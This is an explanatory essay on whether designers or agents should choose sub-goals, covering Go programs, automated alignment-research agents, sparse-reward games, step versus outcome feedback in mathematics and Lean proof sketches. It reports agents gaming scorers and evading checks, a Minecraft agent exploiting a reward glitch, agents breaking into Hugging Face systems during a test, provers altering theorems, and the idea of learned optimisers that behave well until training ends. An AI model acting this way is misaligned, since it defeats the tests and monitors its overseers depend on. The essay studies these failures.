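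Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere. People designed computer vision networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in a picture, and labelled the images the networks learned from. The Go programs partly support Brooks, since DeepMind's engineers wrote AlphaGo Zero's search procedure rather than leaving the program to discover it.

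An objection from Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, matters more to a designer choosing between sub-goals and open search. He pointed out that computing power is of little use without data. A Go program can easily generate as many games as it needs, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. But a warehouse robot breaks things while it learns, and a drug trial takes years. When experience is this hard to get, human knowledge has to make up for the shortage.

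Another advantage of Go is that one side wins every game. AlphaGo Zero received reward only at the end of a game, but even two players making random moves produce a win to learn from. The program also plays against itself, so its opponent is always about as good as it is. The courier robot has no such opponent, and nearly all its random attempts end without a parcel on the desk.

Sutton's lesson is also about progress over decades. He accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, and a designer who needs a working robot this year may reasonably use it.

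### Automated researchers

Language-model agents have extended open search to problems that are harder to simulate than a game of Go. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tried this with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

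Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public tests, and the agent used the score to plan its next attempt. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions, and a monitoring model rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

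For each test, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the untrained model's score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another scores 30%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average. If a method brings no improvement on just one of the tests, its overall score is zero. Methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions were disqualified.

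The best methods worked on all ten failures. They also helped on another test that was hidden from the agents, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single test, the results didn't carry over in this way. So what agents find in an open search depends heavily on how much of the goal the end test covers.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. They add that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

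On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, but the scoring rule gives zero for one missed test, which is especially hard on a first attempt. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human proposals closed 20%, but the first figure uses the best result of each long search and the second is the average of six untested ideas. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. The experiment shows that cheap, repeated trials beat a single careful guess, which is useful to know when an agent costs about $4 an hour to run and a researcher costs $150, but it doesn't establish that the agents had better ideas.

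Chen and colleagues also ran 30 searches that began from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. All the agents had read the same human literature, however, so the result doesn't show that human knowledge was useless. In this respect the agents resemble the original AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, more than AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself. In a trial on sycophancy, removing the literature survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, although each figure comes from a single run.

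The agents also found few strategies as original as AlphaGo's Move 37. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a model judged to be novel, scores on the target tests stayed about the same or improved. But in a separate audit that simulated conversations, the novel method did much better against power seeking and worse against sycophancy.

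*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, looked more directly at how much structure to impose. Nine agents had to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. After five days they had recovered 97% of the performance lost by using the weaker teacher, compared with 23% for two researchers who spent seven days tuning known methods. The agents did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps, from proposing an idea through planning and coding to a full experiment, than when given none. Without a fixed sequence, they ran small experiments first to check whether an idea's main assumption held. Wen and colleagues saw this pattern consistently during development but didn't validate it at full scale.

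Agents made faster progress and reached a better final result when each was given a different, deliberately vague direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas. Specific ideas prepared in advance by another copy of Claude worked much worse than the vague directions. A vague direction spreads out the search without deciding where it ends, which may explain why it helped here while specific human ideas made no difference in the August study.

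Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the winning method brought no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. Agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they search with.

### When reward is too rare

The automated researchers got a score for every method they tried, even if it was a bad one. But many tasks give an agent nothing until it has done most of the work. The classic case is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game in which an explorer has to climb down ladders, dodge a rolling skull and climb up to a key before scoring any points. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN learned dozens of Atari games from the screen image and the score, and played many of them better than people, but it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Five years later, MuZero also scored zero on it, despite being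 strong at Go.

Researchers eventually solved the problem without writing sub-goals, by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda et al., 2018) used two networks to measure how unfamiliar a screen was. One was fixed and produced arbitrary numbers for each screen, and the other was trained to predict those numbers. Its predictions were worse for unfamiliar screens, so the agent received the prediction error as extra reward. The agent averaged about 8,000 points, against about 4,700 for a typical human player.

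Ecoffet and colleagues' Go-Explore, first published in 2019, kept a list of places it had reached, returned to a promising one and explored from there. It averaged over 43,000 points. When the designers also told it which facts about the game mattered, such as the room number and the keys held, the average rose above 650,000. That information is close to the features in a planning sketch. It specifies which differences between situations matter, but not which route to take.

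### Twelve milestones to a diamond

Minecraft, a game set in a randomly generated world of blocks, became the next standard test. To mine a diamond, a player must gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3 as the first program to collect diamonds from scratch, "without human data or curricula". DreamerV3 learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside that model.

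DreamerV3 did have sub-goals. Hafner and colleagues state that it earned one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items in a run. The items were three pickaxes (wooden, stone and iron), the crafting table and furnace needed to make them, six materials (logs, planks, sticks, cobblestone, iron ore and iron ingots), and the diamond. It also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and gained 0.01 for each heart restored. The agent could see the largest number of each item it had held so far, so it could tell which points it had already earned. In effect, this is a reward machine that doesn't specify the order of the sub-goals.

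Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* quotes Danijar Hafner as saying that Dreamer improves without a human "having to tell it exactly what to do". The word "exactly" is important because people did tell the agent that a pickaxe was worth having, though they didn't show it how to make one.

Even with the milestones, the task was hard. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during 100 million steps of play, but by the end they were still finding one in only 0.4% of runs. They scored 9.1 points on average. The best of three older learning methods scored 7.1, and none of the three ever found a diamond. The older methods had the same 12 rewards, so milestones alone weren't enough to find one. The experiment doesn't show how DreamerV3 would do with a reward for the diamond alone.

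These milestones are better chosen than the courier's. An agent can't mine a diamond without making every item on the list, so the rewards don't draw it away from a shorter way of mining one. Some treasure chests contain diamonds, which gives the agent a shortcut like the hatch. But finding a diamond doesn't end the run, so the agent would keep its point and could still collect the other points.

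Milestone tests can fail here too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how OpenAI took an agent called VPT, which had first learned from videos of human play, and trained it with rewards for items. The agent found a glitch that triggered the reward for making a crafting table without producing a usable one. Without a table it couldn't make better tools, so passing the test for one sub-goal blocked the next. An agent that had learned the early steps from people who did them correctly was less likely to get stuck this way.

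Later work still relies on scaffolding. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), obtained diamonds in 0.7% of its runs. It never practised in the real game, but it learned from recordings of human play and trained on several tasks, so it doesn't test open search from scratch. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (August 2026) still scored the diamond task by milestones such as logs, planks and iron.

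### Good and bad surprises

The courier's hatch shows why it is hard to welcome surprises like Move 37 without also accepting some risk. Using the hatch is a clever shortcut if only the parcel matters, but it bypasses a security measure if the lock is there to keep a record. The search and the reward are the same in both cases. The only difference is that in the second case the designer also wanted the record, which the test left out. A Go program's surprises are safe because winning is all the designer wants from it.

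If the designer subtracts a point for using the hatch, the robot can still avoid fetching the key. When a colleague is going into the store-room, it can follow them through the open door, take the parcel and deliver it in 24 moves. This earns 0.76, more than the 0.70 for fetching the key, and the lock again has no record of the robot. If the designer also forbids following people, the robot may learn to wait for someone to carry the parcel out.

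Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. In an example from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an AI system meant to make people happy plans to give them heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine, then to drugs that aren't on any list, then to paying people to administer heroin. Each patch works until the system is capable enough to find the next option, which is usually the one most like the option just blocked.

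The argument depends on three conditions. The agent must choose actions by their results, so that whatever made the blocked option attractive also favours similar options. There must be too many similar options to list, unlike in noughts and crosses, where banning the centre square leaves no near-equivalent. And the designer must be unable to define exactly what they want. The courier's designer can make this last condition false by rewarding a delivery only if the lock has recorded it. Using the hatch then scores −0.18, and the robot has no reason to look for substitutes. This works as long as the record was the only thing missing from the test.

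Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that nobody sensible would build a system that maximises something and then rule out its bad solutions one at a time, so the problem applies to that design, not to AI in general. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives would also turn out to search for a maximum.

Wen and colleagues' experience suggests that competent people do end up patching, at least in their test environments. Their agents discovered that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, which let them ignore the weaker model they were supposed to learn from. They also ran code that they were meant to judge without running it. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. In the August study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of an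 unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39, but warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### When the search finds a searcher

So far the agent's strategies have been unexpected, but its aim has clearly been more reward. Demski and Garrabrant describe a less visible risk. A powerful search through possible programs may find one that itself searches for solutions, with an aim of its own. Hubinger and colleagues set out this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the training process the base optimiser, and a learned program that searches for ways to satisfy an internal objective a mesa-optimiser.

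Training keeps such a program only if it scores well, so its objective has to be useful in training, but it can differ from the designer's. Demski and Garrabrant imagine searching for a pizza-maker and getting one that enjoys kneading dough and chopping ingredients. An objective like that is easier to pursue than "make good pizza" and gives much the same results until circumstances change. Their real-life example is evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who want many other things and who invented contraception.

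A courier that always trained with one box in the store-room might have learned to deliver the parcel, or to deliver any box it finds there. Either way, it would pass the end test until somebody stored a second box. Langosco and colleagues found a similar case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. This shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that the agent contains a search of its own.

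The most worrying version is a learned optimiser that behaves well to survive training, and so would pass every test until it concluded that the tests were over. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it would need to have an objective that reaches beyond the current round of training, understand that training is selecting it, and expect the selection to end.

Demski and Garrabrant use a puzzle to show why more testing might not help. Suppose a designer wants a program that prints only 1s, and a single 0 would be a disaster. Some short programs print 1s for an enormously long time before they print a 0. As programs get longer, the longest such delay grows faster than any formula a computer could calculate, so in the worst case no practical amount of watching is enough. The puzzle assumes that the designer can't read the program, and it doesn't show how often training would produce a program like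 this. It is more a reason to want to be able to inspect what a search has found than a reason to expect the worst from every search.

Sub-goals don't remove this risk, because an agent that learns to reach a sub-goal is also the product of a search. But each search is smaller, which leaves less room for a program with plans of its own, and the designer has more places to check for one.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. A rule against stealing answers would not have covered that aim.

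## Which approach does better in mathematics?

Many mathematics problems have an end test almost as clear as winning at Go. If the answer is 12, a program can check whether the agent wrote 12. The steps in between are harder to test, because when a language model reasons in ordinary language, a person or a program has to judge each step. The results so far depend heavily on who or what does the judging.

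### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a language model from DeepMind on GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. In the outcome-based version, the model wrote many solutions to each problem and trained on those that ended in the right answer. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

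They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step. To find faulty steps, human raters read 200 such solutions from each model.

| Training | How the answer was chosen from 96 attempts | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
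| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

A reward model is a second model trained to score the first one's work. The one in the last row was trained on solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake.

The two kinds of training produced nearly the same share of wrong answers. Outcome-based training needed only the answer to each question, which is one to four tokens long, whereas a human solution runs to hundreds. But its right answers more often had faulty reasoning. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a fault, so the size of that gap is uncertain. If only the faults that both raters saw are counted, the figures in the first two rows are 7.9% and 4.8%.

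In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly worked out six masks a day. It then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and gave the right answer, 12. A check on the final answer rewards this solution as much as one with sound reasoning.

The reward model trained only on final answers judged steps quite well. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they trained the outcome-based model using this reward model's scores instead of rewarding right answers directly, its rate of faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

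They warn that this may be true only in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the outcome. For example, the courier robot that uses the hatch delivers the parcel sooner because it skips the lock. Their general rule is to use outcome feedback when a reliable and complete test of the result exists, and process feedback otherwise.

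### Why step feedback won a year later

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI reached a different result in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with a more capable model and harder problems. They used MATH, a set of competition problems, to compare two reward models built from GPT-4. One learned to predict whether a solution's final answer was right. The other learned from about 800,000 human labels on individual steps, and scored a solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step was correct. One doubtful step can therefore give a solution a low score. For example, four steps rated at 95% and one at 30% give a score of 24%.

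A separate model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. The step-trained reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat the outcome-trained reward model and a vote for the most common answer, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8% and the vote 61.3%.

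Part of the difference from the earlier study comes from the amount of feedback. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels, about one-eightieth as many as Lightman and colleagues, while their outcome-trained reward model learned from 96 solutions to every training problem. So they compared a small amount of expensive step feedback with a large amount of cheap outcome feedback. In smaller experiments, Lightman and colleagues found that these two perform about equally, and that step feedback does better when both kinds cover the same solutions.

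The difficulty of the problems also matters. Most of a model's solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so marking a solution wrong provides very little information, whereas a step label shows where it went wrong.

The smaller experiments also separated two advantages of step feedback. Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label: a check of the final answer, their large step-trained model's verdict on the whole solution, and that model's verdict on each step. The whole-solution verdicts worked better than the final-answer checks because they didn't reward lucky answers like the one about face masks. The step verdicts worked better still, so knowing where a mistake was helped even when lucky answers were no longer rewarded.

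However, Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result covers only choosing between finished solutions, and a model that never learns from the judge's scores can't learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Uesato and colleagues did train a model on each kind of judge, and found almost no difference. Training on the step judge gave 12.9% wrong answers and 3.8% faulty reasoning, against 12.7% and 3.4% for the outcome judge.

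### Training on final answers alone

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far a model could get with rewards for final answers and no learned judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, which began as an ordinary pre-trained language model and learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format. The content of its reasoning did not affect the reward. A program compared its mathematical answers with the known ones and ran its code against tests.

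For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method compared every answer's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Leaving aside the format reward, suppose that four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. Each right answer gets an *A* of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question, just as the courier learns nothing about which way to go until a parcel reaches the desk.

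Unlike the courier, R1-Zero sometimes succeeded before this training began. It answered 15.6% of questions correctly on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. That is about two or three right answers in every 16. Guo and colleagues say that its pre-training data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for the training to select from. After 10,400 rounds of training and more than five million answers, its score had risen to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers was used.

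The solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked its work, revisited earlier steps and tried alternatives, although none of this was explicitly rewarded. Guo and colleagues had skipped the usual stage of imitating human solutions because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could find.

Guo and colleagues gave three reasons for not using a learned reward model to train R1-Zero. In large-scale training, models learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Retraining it to keep up takes a lot of computing power, and it complicates the training process. These reasons apply equally to learned judges of steps and of final answers, and they rejected both. Their argument leaves open whether exact checks on each step would help. R1-Zero's success also doesn't show that rewarding final answers works better than rewarding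 steps, since a fair test would train the same model both ways on the same problems.

A high score on AIME also doesn't measure how often R1-Zero reached the right number by faulty reasoning. Readers noticed that its reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the finished product, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for the share of words in the right language. That reward slightly reduced performance, but people preferred the result. The language reward is a small piece of process supervision, and it is harder to exploit than a score from a trained model because a program calculates it by counting words.

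Training on the examples also hurt mathematics performance at first. An early version of R1 trained on them followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0% on AIME. Further training raised the score to 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero's. Guo and colleagues attribute the temporary drop to the small number of examples.

DeepSeek still needed trained reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, which no program can check. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. Guo and colleagues consider large-scale reinforcement learning for tasks like writing unsolved.

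### Better judges for steps

After R1, researchers kept working on step feedback, partly by looking for cheaper labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one method, Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue from a step several times and scores the step by the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the step scores 0.75. This needs no human labels, but it turns step feedback into a form of outcome feedback. A false step can score well if the model usually recovers from it or reaches the right answer by luck.

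Learned step judges also have trouble with unfamiliar problems. Lightman and colleagues' judge worked on new exam questions, but *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which such judges generally failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. In that study, ordinary language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step did better than the judges. *VeriGate* (2026) repeats DeepSeek's warning that a model trained directly on a step judge's scores can learn to exploit quirks in the judge without reasoning any better.

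Two papers from 2026 address this with exact checks. *LeanPRM* takes step labels from Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and uses them to train a judge that reads only ordinary language. This makes the labels more reliable, but the judge is still a learned model that can be wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the judge with a program. Each type of step declares in advance the kinds of input it takes and output it returns, and the program checks that the step complies. Persuasive wording can't change the result, but the program checks only what the declaration states, so a step that should return a whole number can pass by returning the wrong one.

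### A proof with gaps

In formal proof, software can check every step in full. The prover writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language such as Lean, whose core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from what came before. This also lets the prover write a proof sketch, in which the main argument is complete but relies on lemmas that nobody has proved yet.

Suppose the theorem is that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*. A sketch could look like this:

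1. Lemma A: *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 2. (Gap)
2. Lemma B: *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 3. (Gap)
3. Main argument: a number that is divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6, so the theorem follows from A and B.

In Lean, the word `sorry` marks each gap in a proof, and Lean checks that the rest is sound. In KAOS terms, this confirms that the sub-goals are complete, meaning that the theorem holds if both lemmas do. For a train or a courier, this check is only as reliable as the designer's assumptions about the world, but in a proof the axioms of mathematics replace those assumptions.

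The prover can now work on each gap separately. Since *n*³ − *n* equals (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1), it is the product of three consecutive numbers. At least one of them is even, which proves A, and exactly one is a multiple of 3, which proves B.

Lean also accepts bad sketches. If the only lemma restates the theorem, the sketch passes but the prover still has all the work to do. A lemma can also be false. Suppose the prover replaces Lemma B with "*n*² − 1 is divisible by 3". The main argument still works, because *n*³ − *n* is *n* times *n*² − 1. The new lemma looks promising because it holds for 1, 2, 4 and 5, but it fails for 3, where *n*² − 1 is 8. The prover can prove Lemma A and then search forever for a proof of the new one, and without that proof Lemma A is useless in this sketch.

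### Sketches against whole proofs

The 2022 paper *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, by Albert Jiang and colleagues, introduced the modern version of this method. It turns an informal argument into a formal sketch, and an automatic prover fills the gaps. Later systems let a language model split the remaining gaps further. Hilbert, from 2025, keeps dividing difficult goals into smaller ones and repairs proofs that fail.

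The alternative is to write the whole proof at once and have Lean check it, which can take many attempts. Goedel-Prover made up to 25,600 attempts at its hardest problems, according to Tan's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*.

*ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, August 2026) compared both kinds of system on problems from three sets written in Lean: PutnamBench, from an American university competition; IMO-LeanProofBench, at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad; and CombiBench, which covers combinatorics. The models in the first three rows wrote up to 16 whole proofs per problem. The other systems all used Claude Opus 4.8 and had matched budgets.

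| System | Method | PutnamBench | IMO-LeanProofBench | CombiBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Whole proofs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Whole proofs | 7.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Whole proofs | 12.8% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| ReAct | Alternates reasoning with the use of tools | 35.0% | 15.0% | 27.0% |
| Hilbert | Splits goals repeatedly and repairs failures | 55.5% | 33.3% | 49.0% |
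| LEAP | Also shares lemmas between parts of a proof | 64.7% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| ProofEvolve | Also reuses lemmas from earlier problems | 71.2% | 53.3% | 49.0% |

The top and bottom halves of the table can't be compared fairly, because the systems in the bottom half could do far more work on each problem. ReAct is the better baseline for judging the value of splitting, because it used the same model as Hilbert and had a matched budget, but is a general-purpose method that wasn't designed to divide proofs. Hilbert averaged 45.9% across the three sets, against 25.7% for ReAct. The two systems differ in other ways too, and Ye and colleagues ran all the competitors themselves, so they may have tuned their own system more carefully.

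ProofEvolve's lead over the other splitting systems was largest on the Olympiad problems, which often need several lemmas. On CombiBench, where a proof usually depends on one explicit construction or count, the best three systems were within a percentage point of each other.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2's low scores aren't evidence against sub-goals either. Tan describes splitting hard problems into smaller steps as the system's central idea, but in this evaluation it had to produce complete proofs in only 16 attempts.

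A system can use both methods. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan's LongCat team, 2026) describes a procedure for producing training proofs in which the model first tries to write a whole proof, then corrects it using Lean's error messages, and turns to a sketch only if the theorem remains unproved. This avoids the extra work of sketching easy theorems. In March 2026 the resulting model had the best results of any prover with openly available weights. It solved 97.1% of MiniF2F-Test, an older set of competition problems, with 72 attempts per problem, and 41.5% of PutnamBench with at most 220.

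Tan reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, the highest score among these sources. That score isn't directly comparable with ProofEvolve's 71.2%, because Ye and colleagues left out the problems that ask for a specific value as well as a proof.

In ProofEvolve, people supply the theorem and the procedure, the language model proposes the lemmas, and Lean checks whether they fit together. The results are therefore good evidence for splitting a goal into sub-goals, but much weaker evidence for having a designer choose those sub-goals.

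### Splitting, repair and reuse

Ye and colleagues tested which parts of ProofEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time and running each version five times on the 60 Olympiad problems. Repair means showing the model a rejected step with Lean's error message and asking for a correction. Reuse means applying a result the system has already proved.

| Version | Basic problems solved (of 30) | Advanced problems solved (of 30) | Total |
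|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 22 | 10 | 32 |
| Without reuse | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Without splitting | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Without repair | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Without splitting, the system lost about two-thirds of its solutions. It lost slightly more without repair, but a difference of two problems is too small to show that repair matters more. The three losses of 18, 21 and 23 problems add up to 62, almost twice what the full system solved, so the parts must depend on one another. For example, a good way of splitting a theorem is no use if Lean rejects it over a small mistake that the model can't correct.

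Ye and colleagues conclude that all three parts matter more on the advanced problems, which is true in proportion. Without splitting, the system lost 80% of its advanced solutions and 59% of its basic ones, although it lost more basic solutions in total (13, compared with eight advanced ones).

Tan tested a system that writes programs together with Lean proofs that they are correct. Direct repair alone solved 46.2% of a pilot set of tasks, and adding splitting and the rest of the system raised this to 69.2%. With splitting and a proof reviser, the system then solved seven of 42 previously unsolved tasks from a larger set. Its results on proofs from a real cryptography library were still weak.

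Ye and colleagues also tested reuse on its own. In theory, reusable lemmas save a lot of work when the same result keeps coming up, and the experiments fit this. On artificial theorems built from earlier ones, ProofEvolve solved 19.8% when it kept its library of proved results and 7.3% when it started afresh each time. On 744 competition-style theorems with no such built-in connection, showing a model eight relevant proofs from a library of 5,546 raised its success rate from 49.5% to 53.4%. Showing it eight random proofs from the same library made almost no difference.

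A lemma that is useless in one proof can still be worth keeping. If a proof sketch fails because one of its lemmas is false, the proof of another lemma can be reused in a correct sketch that needs it. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026), a review of the field, says that the true value of a proof lies in the insights and tools it offers the rest of mathematics.

### Scoring an unfinished proof

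Lean's verdict on a theorem is all or nothing, so ProofEvolve needs some other way to decide which unfinished proofs to continue. It gives each goal *s* a score from 0 to 1. A proved goal scores 1, and a goal that the system hasn't yet split scores 0. If the system has split a goal, possibly in several ways, the score comes from the best of them:

$$\rho(s) = \max_{\text{ways of splitting } s} \; \frac{\rho(s_1) + \dots + \rho(s_k)}{k}$$

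Here *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are the sub-goals in one way of splitting *s*. Suppose the system has proved Lemma A, split Lemma B into three cases by the remainder when *n* is divided by 3, and proved two of them. Then B scores 2/3 and the theorem scores (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. The theorem scores 1 only when the proof is complete.

This score measures progress poorly, even though every point in it comes from a result that Lean has checked. The sketch with the false lemma reaches 0.5 as soon as the system proves Lemma A. If the system then splits the false lemma into the same three cases, it can prove the ones for remainders of 1 and 2, and the theorem again scores about 0.83, although this sketch is impossible to complete. A sketch with nine trivial lemmas and one impossible one reaches 0.9. Because the system prioritizes high-scoring attempts, it could put much of its effort into a hopeless one.

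ProofEvolve reduces this risk by keeping attempts with different structures, so one high-scoring dead end can't displace all the other attempts. It also doesn't train the model on the score, so the model can't learn to pad its sketches with easy lemmas. In the experiments, failed runs typically proved some of their sub-goals and then stopped making progress.

### What an exact check guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms the proof uses, but people still have to check that the axioms and the statement are the right ones. The LongCat team found proofs that passed because the model had altered the theorem or introduced its own axioms. The team now uses a separate program to compare the structure of each proof with the original statement. Ye and colleagues checked which axioms each solution relied on, and found no false proofs when they re-verified more than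 400 solutions.

The statement must also match what its author meant. Tan notes that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a major result in modern mathematics, a team of experts took a month just to translate the statement of the key theorem into Lean. Language models can now do some of this translation, but the LongCat team found that they sometimes change the meaning of a problem, and it uses another language model to filter out these mistakes. So even a system with an exact checker can depend on a learned model to judge whether it is checking the right statement.

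The problem is worse for programs, because a specification can easily leave something out. If a sorting program only has to return a list in order, it can return an empty list every time and still be proved to meet its specification. Tan saw this kind of failure when he trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The average reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. He then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work using the verifier's feedback. On the remaining tasks, training raised the share of programs that passed from 9.7% to 31.1%.

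## Should the designer or the agent choose the sub-goals?

The language model in ProofEvolve proposed its own lemmas, while the courier's designer wrote the list of key, door and desk by hand. A designer could also have a language model read "bring the parcel to the desk", look at a floor plan and write the list before the robot moves. If training rewards that model whenever the robot delivers, the model can learn to write lists that suit the robot. Experiments from 2026 cover all these arrangements, mostly with small models.

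### Sub-tasks from the designer

In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) wrote a fixed list of sub-tasks for each of four environments and used it to divide the reward. The six sub-tasks for ScienceWorld, a text game in which the agent does school science experiments, include finding the right objects, acting in the right order and applying the right scientific principle.

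Their baseline was the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, which compares each attempt's total reward with those of other attempts at the same task. Suppose two attempts both earn 0.4. In attempt A the agent fails to collect everything it needs, and in attempt B it collects everything but misreads the result. The baseline treats these attempts as equally good throughout. In the new method, the model grades each attempt from 1 to 5 on every sub-task and names the turn that decided it. If *R* is the attempt's reward and *g*ₖ its grade on sub-task *k*, that sub-task's share is

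$$r_k = R \cdot \frac{g_k - 1}{\sum_j (g_j - 1)}$$

With two sub-tasks and invented grades, the shares are:

| | Collecting objects | Interpreting the result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | grade 2, share 0.08 | grade 5, share 0.32 |
| Attempt B | grade 5, share 0.32 | grade 2, share 0.08 |
| Average share | 0.20 | 0.20 |

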